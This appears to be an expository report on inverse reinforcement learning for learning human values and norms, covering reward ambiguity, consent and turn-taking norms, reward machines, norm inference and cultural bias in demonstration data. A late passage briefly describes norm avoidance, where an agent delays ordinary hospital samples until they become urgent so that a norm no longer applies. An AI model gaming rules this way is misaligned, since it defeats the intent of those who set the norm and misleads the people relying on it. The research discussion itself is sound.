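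One study applied inverse reinforcement learning to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of driving recorded in twelve weeks. The program described the road network's more than 300,000 segments by 22 features, such as road type, speed and kinds of turn. It learned a weight for each feature from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted routes for the other 7,403. On average, its predictions shared 79 per cent of their distance with the route the driver took, against 72 per cent for the fastest route. It got at least nine-tenths of the distance right on 53 per cent of trips, against 43 per cent for the fastest route. The study did not check whether the learned weights matched what the drivers cared about.

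Ziebart and colleagues compared their formula with an alternative in which the demonstrator chooses one action at a time. If three paths are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, their formula gives each path a probability of one third. The alternative gives one half to the path that doesn't share its first turn and one quarter to each of the others. They argue that equally good paths should be equally probable, but a person at a junction may well choose one turn at a time.

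The choice of formula affects the inferred values. Suppose the hospital had two quiet corridors of equal length that begin with the same left turn, and the porter still avoided the patient nine times in ten. With the weight on minutes fixed at −1, the penalty w is about 4.5 under the formula of Ziebart and colleagues and about 5.2 under the rival formula.

### Working out the porter's penalty

With the original two routes, a program that adjusted both weights freely from zero would again infer that the porter likes walking, at about +0.66 a minute. One pair of routes cannot separate the two features, because the quieter route is always also the longer one. The calculation therefore needs a fact from outside the recordings, that people would rather not waste time. The reward is then minus the number of minutes, minus a further w if the porter disturbs the patient.

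The model also needs a number b for how consistently the porter picks the better option. At b = 0 the porter chooses at random, and when b is large the porter almost never takes the worse route. Ziebart and colleagues don't write b separately, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every weight.

The odds of the quiet route against the short one are then exp(−5b) / exp(−b(2 + w)), which simplifies to exp(b(w − 3)). The recordings show odds of nine to one, so:

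b(w − 3) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

If b = 1, w is about 5.2, and an undisturbed patient is worth a little over five minutes of walking.

The equation has two unknowns, though, and the recordings don't determine b. The same behaviour could come from a less consistent porter who cared more about the patient or a more consistent one who cared less. These explanations can be told apart only when the length of the detour varies. If the quiet route takes d minutes longer than the short one, the odds become exp(b(w − d)).

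| Consistency b | Penalty w | Quiet route chosen when 3 minutes longer | Quiet route chosen when 8 minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 90% | 42% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 90% | 6% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 90% | 0.04% |

All three rows fit the recordings equally well. For the longer detour, the first row predicts that the porter will spare the patient nearly half the time, and the last predicts that the porter almost never will. Recording a few nights with a different detour would help to choose between the rows, but recording more nights on the same two routes would not.

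The porter's one lapse in ten also makes an estimate possible. If the porter had taken the quiet route every time, every increase in w would have improved the fit, and the estimate would have had no upper limit. An exemplar who never slips gives this method less evidence about how much they would sacrifice.

### Planning with the inferred reward

To plan with inferred rewards in their grid experiment, Abbeel and Ng used value iteration, which gives every state a provisional value and then repeatedly updates it:

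V(s) ← R(s) + γ max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′)

Each update sets a state's value to its own reward plus the discounted value of the best available next step. When the values stop changing, the robot takes whichever action leads to the highest expected value. In a new building, the robot's engineers would replace the transition probabilities P and keep the reward. Planning is also a step within IRL, since Abbeel and Ng's loop solves a new planning problem in every round.

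A robot that plans with w = 5.2 scores the quiet route at −5 and the short route at −7.2, so it always takes the quiet route and disturbs the patient less often than the porter did. A robot that chose routes according to the maximum-entropy probabilities would disturb the patient once in ten trips, as the porter did.

Which robot is better depends on why the porter hurried on the tenth trip. If the porter was tired, the first robot has improved on its exemplar by not copying a mistake. But if the sample was urgent, the porter was right to hurry, and the first robot has failed to learn good judgement. Recordings without a feature for urgency look the same in both cases.

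The uncertainty about b affects the robot's plans. The porter's ten trips are consistent with penalties of 7.4, 5.2 and 4.1, but when the detour adds six minutes, a robot with a penalty of 7.4 takes it, while robots with the other two penalties go past the patient.

### What the methods take for granted

The algorithms share four assumptions, and an error in any of them can turn up as an error in the inferred values.

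- **A near-optimal demonstrator.** Ng and Russell's constraints require perfect choices. Abbeel and Ng let the demonstrator fall short of the best policy, but promise only to do about as well. Maximum-entropy IRL allows mistakes as long as they are random and mostly cheap. A porter who had never heard of the short route would take the long one every night, and all of these methods would put that down to concern for the patient.
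- **Known features.** Somebody has to list in advance what the demonstrator might care about. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state and action would allow any reward at all, but a reward in that form would say nothing about states missing from the recordings.
- **Known dynamics.** The learner needs the right probabilities for what each action leads to. The calculation for the porter assumed that walking past always disturbs the patient. If it does so only one time in five, and the porter knows this, the same conduct implies a penalty of about 26.
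- **A Markov reward.** The reward depends only on the present state and action, which makes obligations such as the tenant's rent hard to represent.

The first assumption is the hardest to fix, because people's mistakes follow patterns. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs, and note that repeated mistakes mislead any method that treats errors as random. Researchers have built IRL programs that infer particular biases, such as valuing the near future too highly, together with the preferences, but each program covers only the biases its designers thought of. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that every IRL algorithm needs a model of how behaviour follows from preferences,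 and that in people the true relationship is very complex.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

The porter is one case of a general problem called reward ambiguity, in which many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the extent of this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including demonstrations, and found that some of it often remains even with unlimited data. The ambiguity matters for a robot if the competing rewards would ever lead it to act differently.

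Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which plan is best, and neither does adding the same amount to the total for every trip. But adding the same amount to every minute can change the best plan, because trips differ in length. If the reward is −1 per minute and an engineer adds 2, it becomes +1 per minute, and the robot can increase its total reward by taking longer.

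A reward of zero everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's constraints for any demonstrator, because every policy is optimal under it. It is useless to a robot because it gives no reason to choose one route over another. Maximum-entropy IRL easily excludes it in the porter's case, because zero reward predicts that the porter takes each route half the time.

*Potential-based shaping* produces rewards that look very different and have the same best policies. An engineer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

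F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The course notes *Inverse RL* cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell for this analysis. Suppose that the spot beside the trolley has a potential of 6, everywhere else has 0, and there is no discount. The robot gains 6 when it arrives there, beside the sleeping patient, and loses 6 when it moves on, so the short route's total is unchanged. On any path, the potential of each intermediate spot is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. This leaves only the potential of the starting point and, if the trip ends, of the destination. The reward table could suggest that the robot was designed to stay beside sleeping patients, but its optimal behaviour is unchanged because the remaining potentials don't depend on the route.

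For maximum-entropy models, researchers can write down every reward that produces a given policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula, which without its time indices is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

where ν can be any function of the state. With ν at zero, the porter's reward is log 0.9 for the quiet route and log 0.1 for the short one. That explains the porter's conduct exactly and doesn't mention minutes or patients. Other choices of ν give other rewards with the same policy.

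This ambiguity is harmless only while actions keep leading to the same places. The last term is an average over next states, so if the hospital moves a lift, the terms may no longer cancel. In a numerical example in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gave their program the exact optimal policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. The program still found a reward that closely reproduced the policy but clearly differed from the true reward.

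The trade-off between b and w is a harmful ambiguity because it changes how many minutes a patient's sleep is worth. One cautious response is to keep every reward that fits the demonstrations and take only actions that are justified under all of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with a *feasible reward set*, which for a single optimal demonstrator contains every suitably scaled reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. For a porter who always took the quiet route, it would contain every w from 3 upwards. A detour of up to three minutes is justified under all of these values, so a robot could take one without knowing w. Whether a six-minute detour is justified depends on w, so the robot would have to ask somebody.

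### Telling values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann found a worse ambiguity than any of these. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into conduct and includes all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner would produce π whatever reward it received. Conduct alone therefore cannot rule out any values. More observation would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

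Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In the porter's case these would be:

- The porter wants nothing and takes these routes anyway.
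- The porter wants only to do whatever the porter in fact does, and always succeeds.
- The porter wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always picks the worst option.

A programmer could build each of these from a description of the porter's conduct by adding a few lines.

Another, more dangerous explanation puts a minus sign in front of both the values and the planning in the correct account of the porter. In this version, the porter wants to disturb patients but is so bad at it that they usually sleep. This explanation fits the same conduct, and the program that expresses it is only a few symbols longer. A robot that adopted these values and planned competently would wake every patient it could.

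They proved these results for any reasonable programming language, meaning one in which a few basic operations have short programs. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with facts about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct explanation of those people's behavior would have to include the size of each such effect.

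This part of the argument has a gap. A full account of human bias is long, but so is any program that reproduces human conduct in detail. If people really do act by wanting things and planning how to get them, the shortest program for their conduct might already contain their true wants, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. An argument similar to the original would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which few physicists would accept. However, this objection does not apply to the explanation with the two minus signs, which remains about as short as the correct one.

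A more practical reply is that people say what they want. The porter might remark, "I should have gone the long way round last night." This helps a great deal, but only if the robot assumes that the porter is sincere and knows what they want, which observation alone cannot establish either. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of them, because people constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and often agree. They hope a few of these assumptions and enough data will suffice. One attempt they consider promising starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit a person whose errors are systematic.

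The calculation for the porter relied on a normative assumption when it counted minutes as negative reward. Choosing an exemplar adds another. When the nurses on a ward name this porter as someone to imitate, they imply that the porter wants good things and mostly achieves them. This rules out the interpretation that the porter wants to wake patients but keeps failing. An exemplar is therefore more useful here than an arbitrary demonstrator, about whom nobody has made such a judgement. The nurses' choice doesn't settle whether w is 4.1 or 7.4.

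People can also supply assumptions by naming the relevant values in advance. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues start from a list of labelled values for a task and give each one its own reward. Their program learns how to measure each value and, separately, how much weight each person gives it. The result is easier to check than a single unexplained reward, because a person can look at a weight and say it seems wrong. They tested the method in simulations of firefighting and of route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the route simulation, the values tended to rise and fall together, which made it harder to learn each one's weight.

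## Norms that depend on history, consent and reasons

If a patient told the night nurse an hour ago that she didn't want to be moved, the nurse should leave her where she is, even though nothing in the room now shows that she refused. A reward that depends only on the present state cannot take her refusal into account unless the state records it.

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) made this one of their main objections to learning ethics by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They were responding to Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's proposal that machines could acquire human values this way.

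### What people ask about an action

The argument starts from how people judge each other. When someone opens a fire hydrant, onlookers want to know what the person intended, because this affects which consequences they blame the person for. They may ask for reasons, such as putting out a fire or keeping people safe. They also consider norms, which can conflict. For example, opening the hydrant to cool local children in a heatwave may break water restrictions during a drought. They also ask about counterfactuals, such as what the person would have done if there had been no fire.

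Arnold and colleagues argue that a system that only tracks preferences cannot explain its actions in these ways. A robot standing in a queue might have to explain how it learned to queue, what it is queueing for, or how queues work. The same norm can also lead to different behaviour, as when one carer calls a nurse for someone in pain and another holds the person's hand.

The objection is too strong about intentions and counterfactuals. An inferred reward is an estimate of what the demonstrator was aiming at. Engineers can also use it to answer some counterfactual questions. For example, they can delete the sleeping patient from the map, run the planner again and see that the robot would have taken the short route.

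The objection is stronger for norms and reasons. If the reward function subtracts 10 points for waking a patient and 1 point for each minute taken, the robot will wake someone to save eleven minutes, even if its owners meant to forbid waking patients. The reason "because you asked me not to" refers to a past event, which the robot's state may not include.

### Taking turns

The formal example in the paper has three states and uses only letters, but we can picture it as a delivery robot. The robot collects medicines from a pharmacy (s₁) that lies between Ward A (s₀) and Ward B (s₂). From either ward it can only return to the pharmacy (action a₀). From the pharmacy it can go to Ward B (a₁) or to Ward A (a₂). Two norms require it to serve the wards in turn:

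- After Ward A, go to the pharmacy and then to Ward B.
- After Ward B, go to the pharmacy and then somewhere other than Ward B.

Starting from Ward A, the correct actions are a₀, a₁, a₀, a₂, and then the same four again. No reward on these states and actions can teach the robot to do this:

1. When the robot is at the pharmacy, its state is s₁ whichever ward it came from.
2. The reward depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. The best total it can collect after choosing Ward B is therefore the same on every visit, and so is the best total after choosing Ward A.
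3. If Ward B offers the higher total on one visit, it does so on all of them, and the best policy always goes to Ward B. The same reasoning applies to Ward A.
4. If the totals are equal, taking turns is one of the best policies, but so is every other pattern of visits.

Arnold and colleagues conclude that any policy learned this way will break the norms half the time. This is true if we check the policy's choices along the demonstrator's path, but a robot that follows its own policy usually does worse. If it always chooses Ward B, it is right on its first visit to the pharmacy and wrong on every later one. If it always chooses Ward A, it is wrong every time, because it has always just come from Ward A. A robot that tosses a coin is wrong on half its visits.

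The problem is easy to fix once engineers know what is missing. If the state records which ward the robot visited last, the pharmacy becomes two states, and giving a point for the correct choice in each produces the alternation. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting". Engineers could also put the robot's whole history into the state and then merge the histories that are morally alike, which Arnold and colleagues call "moral grouping". They object that IRL does neither by itself.

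### A care robot and a patient's consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the objection with a simulated care robot. At each step, the patient has a 10 per cent chance of consenting to care and a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing consent, and otherwise gives no signal. The robot should give care if and only if the patient's last signal was consent.

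The state contained three facts: whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the patient had just consented, and whether the patient had just withdrawn consent. Consent and withdrawal never occurred at the same step, so there were six possible states. The researchers deliberately left out whether consent was currently in force.

In each trial, a planner that knew the norm produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. An IRL program inferred a reward from them, and the robot then acted on that reward for 30 runs of the same length. In each of the 500 trials, the robot acted wrongly in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted.

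Kasenberg and colleagues blame the missing memory. However, the six states do contain enough information to obey the norm. The robot could give care after consent, stop after a withdrawal, and otherwise repeat whatever it did last. If it has obeyed the norm so far, its own last action shows what the patient wants. (After one slip it would repeat the mistake until the next signal, which comes after about five steps on average.)

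IRL failed here for a different reason. The program assigned rewards only to states. The robot's action determines whether "care given" will be true in the next state but doesn't affect the patient's signals. So if giving care leads to states with higher rewards, it does so from every state, and the best policy is either always to give care or never to. Either policy is wrong about half the time, which fits the results. A reward on pairs of states and actions, which the paper's definition of IRL allows, could have represented the correct rule.

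The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the three-state example. Recording the last action would not help the delivery robot, because its last action before reaching the pharmacy is always a₀.

### Adding the missing fact to the state

Kasenberg and colleagues argue against responding to both examples by adding the missing fact to the state, because nobody will know beforehand which facts to add. They also argue that people who think IRL is sufficient must be making at least one of three assumptions.

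The paper rejects the assumption that designers will foresee every morally relevant fact about the past, because knowing which facts will matter to an unknown norm is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". That claim is too strong, because a designer who records the last consent signal has not told the robot that care should follow consent. The robot still has to learn that from the demonstrations. Choosing what to record takes the same kind of foresight as listing features, which IRL needs anyway. But designers' foresight is limited, and one who thought of consent may not have thought of promises.

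Another assumption is that the state includes everything that might matter. The only safe choice is then to use the robot's entire history as the state, but no history ever occurs twice. With six states, the care robot could have about 2 × 10²³ different 30-step histories, although to follow the norm it only needs to remember whether it currently has consent.

The remaining assumption is that some mechanism will add the right memory while the robot learns. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that this could work. A recurrent neural network, for instance, carries a set of numbers forward from step to step and can learn to store whatever information helps. But they doubt this would suit ethics, because people can't easily interpret the stored numbers.

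A *reward machine* keeps the memory in a more readable form, as a small diagram of nodes. Events in the world move the robot from one node to another, and the reward depends on both the event and the current node. The consent norm needs two nodes, one for when consent stands and one for when it doesn't. A world state paired with a node contains all the history that matters, so ordinary planning works on these pairs.

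Researchers have since learned such machines from behaviour alone. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, score each candidate machine by how well it explains the expert's choices, given what had happened before each one. Their program repeatedly changes the candidate at random and usually keeps changes that improve the score. In three small grid worlds, the learner did at least as well as the expert. In the coffee-delivery task, it averaged 0.68 points to the expert's 0.55, because the expert made random mistakes that the learner did not copy. The researchers had to supply the relevant events, the number of nodes and the possible reward values.

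Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use the expert's behaviour to find where memory is needed. If an expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the reward machine. For example, a nurse might go from the pharmacy to Ward B after visiting Ward A, but to Ward A after visiting Ward B. The program collects such pairs of histories and searches for the smallest machine that fits them all. They prove that this recovers the true machine, apart from differences that never affect behaviour, if the program is given the expert's policy for long enough histories.

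That method still needs someone to label the events. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, removes this requirement. On a grid of 16 cells, their program inferred both the order in which an expert patrolled four rooms and which cells belonged to which room. The full method stored 414 million pairs of histories, which took about 25 gigabytes. A version that selected which histories to query stored fewer than 300,000 pairs and finished in about one hour instead of two.

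These results answer much of the objection in principle, since a program can learn what it has to remember without being told. But Shehab and colleagues assume access to the expert's policy after every relevant history, while a hospital would have only a limited set of recordings. They describe the work as a foundational step, not yet a practical solution.

### Inferring a norm instead of a reward

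Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer to infer the norm itself, written as a logical formula. Their method, which they call norm inference, first appeared in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). It uses linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- X *p* means that *p* is true at the next step.
- G *p* means that *p* is true now and at every later step.
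- F *p* means that *p* is true now or at some later step.
- *p* U *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true.

The first half of the consent norm is G(consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)). This means that whenever the patient consents, the robot gives care at each following step until the patient withdraws consent. The second half swaps the roles of consentGiven and consentWithdrawn.

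The program judges a candidate formula as follows:

1. It converts the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads what is true at each step and remembers only what the formula requires.
2. It pairs every state of the world with every state of the automaton. As with a reward machine, these pairs have the Markov property.
3. It calculates the *violation cost*, which is the smallest number of steps that someone would have to delete for the remaining steps to satisfy the formula. Later steps count for less. If the norm is "always quiet", the robot makes a noise at steps 3 and 4, and the discount factor is 0.9, the cost is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, or about 1.39.
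4. It compares the demonstrator's cost with that of random behaviour. A formula that is true whatever happens costs the demonstrator nothing, but it costs a random agent nothing either, so it explains nothing.

The program also selects for short formulas. It uses genetic programming, starting with 100 formulas and swapping and altering their parts over 50 generations. It keeps a formula if no other is both shorter and better at explaining the behaviour.

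In one test relevant to intentions, the demonstrator kept trying to reach a good state, but each attempt had only a 1 per cent chance of success. When the program scored formulas by what had happened, 18 of 20 runs returned a formula that can never be true. All 20 runs returned the correct norm, "always good", when the program scored formulas by the demonstrator's actions instead.

In the other test, a vacuum-cleaning robot had to clean a room without running down its battery. The program never recovered the demonstrator's formula, but it found shorter ones, such as "the room is always clean", that lead to the same behaviour. Norms inferred from behaviour are therefore ambiguous too. The action-based search took about nine hours, although this world had only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL could represent the goals in both tests and would probably have learned them faster.

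Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless consider norm inference the better choice when nobody knows what drives the demonstrator. IRL can fail if the demonstrator follows a norm about time, whereas norm inference may do reasonably well even if the demonstrator is only maximising a reward. They tested the claim about norm inference in 50 trials on a grid of 16 cells, giving every cell a new random reward in each trial. In many cases, a robot following the inferred norm collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

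They did not report running norm inference on the consent problem, where it was supposed to have the advantage. They expected it to find the norm in principle but to take a long time, because the formula is complex. Norm inference also needs people to supply propositions such as "consent given". They concede this and reply that IRL usually depends on given features in much the same way.

A formula is clearly better than a weight for accountability. A robot that has learned the consent norm as a formula can tell a patient that it stopped because she withdrew her consent, and she can correct the rule if it is wrong. The formula still doesn't explain why consent matters, so it gives only some of the reasons that Arnold and colleagues ask for. It also doesn't show that the robot acts for the right reasons.

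### Norms that conflict or apply only sometimes

A patient may refuse medicine that a doctor has told the robot to deliver, so the robot also needs to know which norm matters more. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) infer this from how a demonstrator acts when norms conflict. People supply the norms as formulas, and the program looks for the norm weights under which the best norm-following policy comes closest to the demonstrator's observed behaviour.

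The test used a grid of nine cells. The demonstrator wanted to spend time in a good cell and avoid a bad cell directly in the way. Its path depended on the ratio between how much avoiding the bad cell mattered and how much reaching the good one did. Below a ratio of about 1.8, the demonstrator walked straight through the bad cell. At higher ratios it took a short detour and then a longer one, and above about 14 it gave up on the good cell.

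The program reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly in three of four cases, but its weights were less accurate. In one case the two norms were equally important, but the program gave them weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. With either pair of weights, the policy goes straight through the bad cell, so the program could not tell from the demonstrations which pair was right. The porter's choices left the value of a patient's sleep uncertain for the same reason. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which according to the paper makes the method impractical for real systems.

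Many norms apply only in certain circumstances. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues give each norm its own reward function and also learn a function that estimates which norms are active. They keep the context, such as which guests at a party want a drink, separate from the robot's own state. Ten guests who may or may not want a drink make 1,024 possible contexts, but the number of reward functions grows only in proportion to the number of guests.

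In simulations of a party, a robot waiter learned to approach guests who wanted something and avoid those who didn't. The method's running time grew linearly with the number of guests, while that of three standard IRL methods grew exponentially. But the function that activates norms uses only the present state and context. This works at the party because the robot can always see what each guest wants. For the care robot, someone would have to include current consent in the context, which brings back the problem of the missing fact.

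Other researchers work with explicit norms and their exceptions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) attaches a context to each norm and resolves conflicts between norms by whether one's scope lies inside the other's and which is older. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a learning agent supervised by advisers that weigh arguments about whether a norm applies. A separate algorithm extracts these arguments from data, so people don't have to write them all.

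Alcaraz also warns that exceptions may lead to norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to bring about the circumstances that cancel a norm. For instance, if a hospital robot may pass a sleeping patient only when a sample is urgent, it could delay ordinary samples until they become urgent.

### Learning a community's norms from its reactions

By late 2026, researchers were also testing whether language models could learn a community's unfamiliar norms from evidence including conduct and *sanctions*, the community's responses to violations. Sanctions make this easier in one respect than learning from an exemplar, who may never break the norm and so never show what happens to someone who does.

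In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer among agents debating exam questions. The group had an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word, and its members refused to share their reasoning with anyone who broke it. A newcomer that could only look back at past debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a leading model. It did much better with an added component designed to work out the rule and edit the newcomer's messages to follow it.

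However, the newcomers also copied habits that the group did not enforce. In one case the only rule was to include a certain symbol, but the model also treated another symbol and two odd words as compulsory. This copying continued even when the researchers penalised it. A robot that learns from an admired nurse has the same problem of separating norms from mannerisms.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated world of cafés, shops and other public places. A newcomer has 200 steps to discover a hidden norm while running its own errands, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks the norm. Some of the 50 norms depend on the newcomer's own history, such as a rule that it must visit a certain area before sitting down. The researchers then test whether the newcomer can finish new errands without breaking the norm, both in the same place and in an unfamiliar one.

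The language models tested included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best of them succeeded in 55.3 per cent of the tests. The models could sometimes correct themselves after being sanctioned, but they made poor use of other agents' behaviour and the sanctions those agents received. Learning from exemplars depends on this kind of evidence, and further training did little to improve the models' use of it.

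## Cultural bias in demonstrations

A robot that learns from recordings of a nurse will pick up her local habits along with her moral ones. Critics call this bias, but they use the word for at least four different problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

- **Wrongdoing.** The demonstrator does something wrong by any standard, such as stealing, and the robot learns to do it too.
- **Omission.** The recordings leave a group out. If every recorded patient is under 60, the robot has no evidence of how the nurse treats older ones.
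- **False generality.** The recordings are accurate about one community, and the robot's makers treat that community's norms as everyone's.
- **Missing features.** The designers' list of features has no entry for something another community cares about. Suppose a nurse waits four minutes outside a room because the patient is praying, and the robot measures only minutes and patients woken. IRL can then explain the wait only by supposing that the nurse doesn't mind losing time. More recordings of the same nurse would strengthen this mistake.

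Stealing has little to do with culture, but it is the easiest case to follow.

### A shopper who steals

Arnold and colleagues illustrate it with a toy problem called ShopWorld. An agent with 50 dollars stands in a shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. It can pick the trinket up, put it down, buy it or leave. If it leaves without paying, the shop sometimes catches it and imposes a penalty of 100. (Under the rules as written, the agent gets the trinket's value even then.)

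If we ignore a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop, buying the trinket is worth 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it is worth 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of being caught, so stealing is worth more than buying whenever p is below 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, stealing is worth 50, and an ordinary reinforcement learner will soon learn to steal.

An IRL program trained on this thief's behavior will infer a reward in which trinkets are good and both paying and penalties are bad. This describes the thief correctly, but a robot that plans with the inferred reward will steal as well. Adding a feature for theft wouldn't help, because nothing in the thief's behavior suggests a negative weight on it.

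Deleting every recording that contains a theft wouldn't be enough either. If the chance of being caught were 40 per cent, stealing would be worth only 20, so the same selfish shopper would pay. The shopper would then look honest in the recordings, like the nurse who behaves well only in front of the supervisor. Using an exemplar helps here, provided that the people who chose the exemplar know how the exemplar behaves when nobody is checking.

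Arnold and colleagues accept that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem. They object to IRL in particular because its training is opaque, which makes it hard to correct the robot afterwards, for example by talking to it. This objection is convincing if the reward is a large neural network, but if the reward is a short list of weights, an engineer can see that theft has a weight of zero and change it.

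### The argument from culture

The cultural objection is harder to answer, because it applies even when every demonstrator behaves well by local standards:

1. Moral norms differ between cultures.
2. Demonstrations come from only a few cultures.
3. IRL cannot tell a local custom from a moral requirement.
4. A robot that learns ethics by IRL will therefore impose the customs of a few cultures on everyone else.

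The largest body of evidence on moral differences comes from *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Its website showed visitors a driverless car that was about to kill someone and asked whether it should swerve or stay on course. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million choices. The researchers estimated how much each of nine factors changed a character's chance of being spared. Being young instead of old, for example, added 49 percentage points. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

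The researchers grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women.

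Norms do differ, but perhaps less than the objection suggests. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) reused these data and noted that preferences on number, age and social status had the same direction in every ranked country. On a scale where 0 marks the weakest national preference and 1 the strongest, the United States scores 0.68 for saving more people and Japan scores 0. Japanese respondents still preferred to save more people, but were less willing to let numbers override other considerations. In IRL terms, the weights had the same sign but different sizes. A weight of the wrong size can still change what a robot does, as the hospital robot's detours showed.

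The experiment also recorded what people thought a car should do, which may differ from how they behave. The respondents were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they may not represent their countries. They report a correlation of 0.49 between a country's distance from the United States in these answers and its cultural distance from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs, as a sign that the answers are meaningful.

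Critics have mostly objected to how people might use the results. *A Category Mistake* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, argues that dilemmas like these cannot measure how ethically a machine decides. According to the post, Awad described the experiment's purpose as purely descriptive, but some of the team later proposed using the data to guide what machines should do. Members of the team have replied, in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, that they don't think the popular choice is always right and want only to inform policymakers about their constituents' views. That is a fair defence of a survey, but it helps IRL less, because no policymaker intervenes between the recordings and the reward unless someone deliberately adds that step.

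*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) raises a different objection, that the Moral Machine experiment works out what one driver should do and then makes it the rule for all driverless cars. Learning from exemplars raises the same difficulty. A nurse who holds the lift for a late visitor is being kind, but if forty robots did this all day, people waiting upstairs would be unable to use the lift.

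### Where robot demonstrations come from

Robot companies now buy first-person video of people doing chores. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that one Californian supplier, Micro1, has about 4,000 people filming in 71 countries, who send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. At first sight, this seems to cast doubt on the claim that demonstrations come from only a few cultures.

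Buyers decide what is filmed, so the number of countries represented is a poor guide to whose norms a robot will learn. The founder of another supplier, Objectways, told Yang that 90 per cent of his customers are in the United States. Some pay extra for video from American homes, where wages can be three times those in India or Vietnam, because they expect Americans to buy the first robots. China has announced plans for at least 60 robot training centres of its own.

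People who are filmed to train robots may have little say in the process. *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan, 2026) describes workers in India who earn money by filming their daily chores. Others don't know what the film is for. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India for 90 dollars a month. Nobody had chosen her as a model of good conduct or asked whether she wanted to be one. Her employer had told her on three occasions to wear a camera, and she learned from the reporter that the video would train robots.

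Academic collections are also narrower than their titles suggest. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset "from around the world" with 1,362 hours of video from 2,087 demonstrators. The universities involved are in the United States and Switzerland, and companies supplied nearly all the demonstrators. The researchers deliberately varied who was filmed, but they did so to capture differences such as height, posture and hand movement. A dataset's origins also shape the models trained on it, and *Zeva-Ego* (2026) describes a robot model trained on all 1,362 hours.

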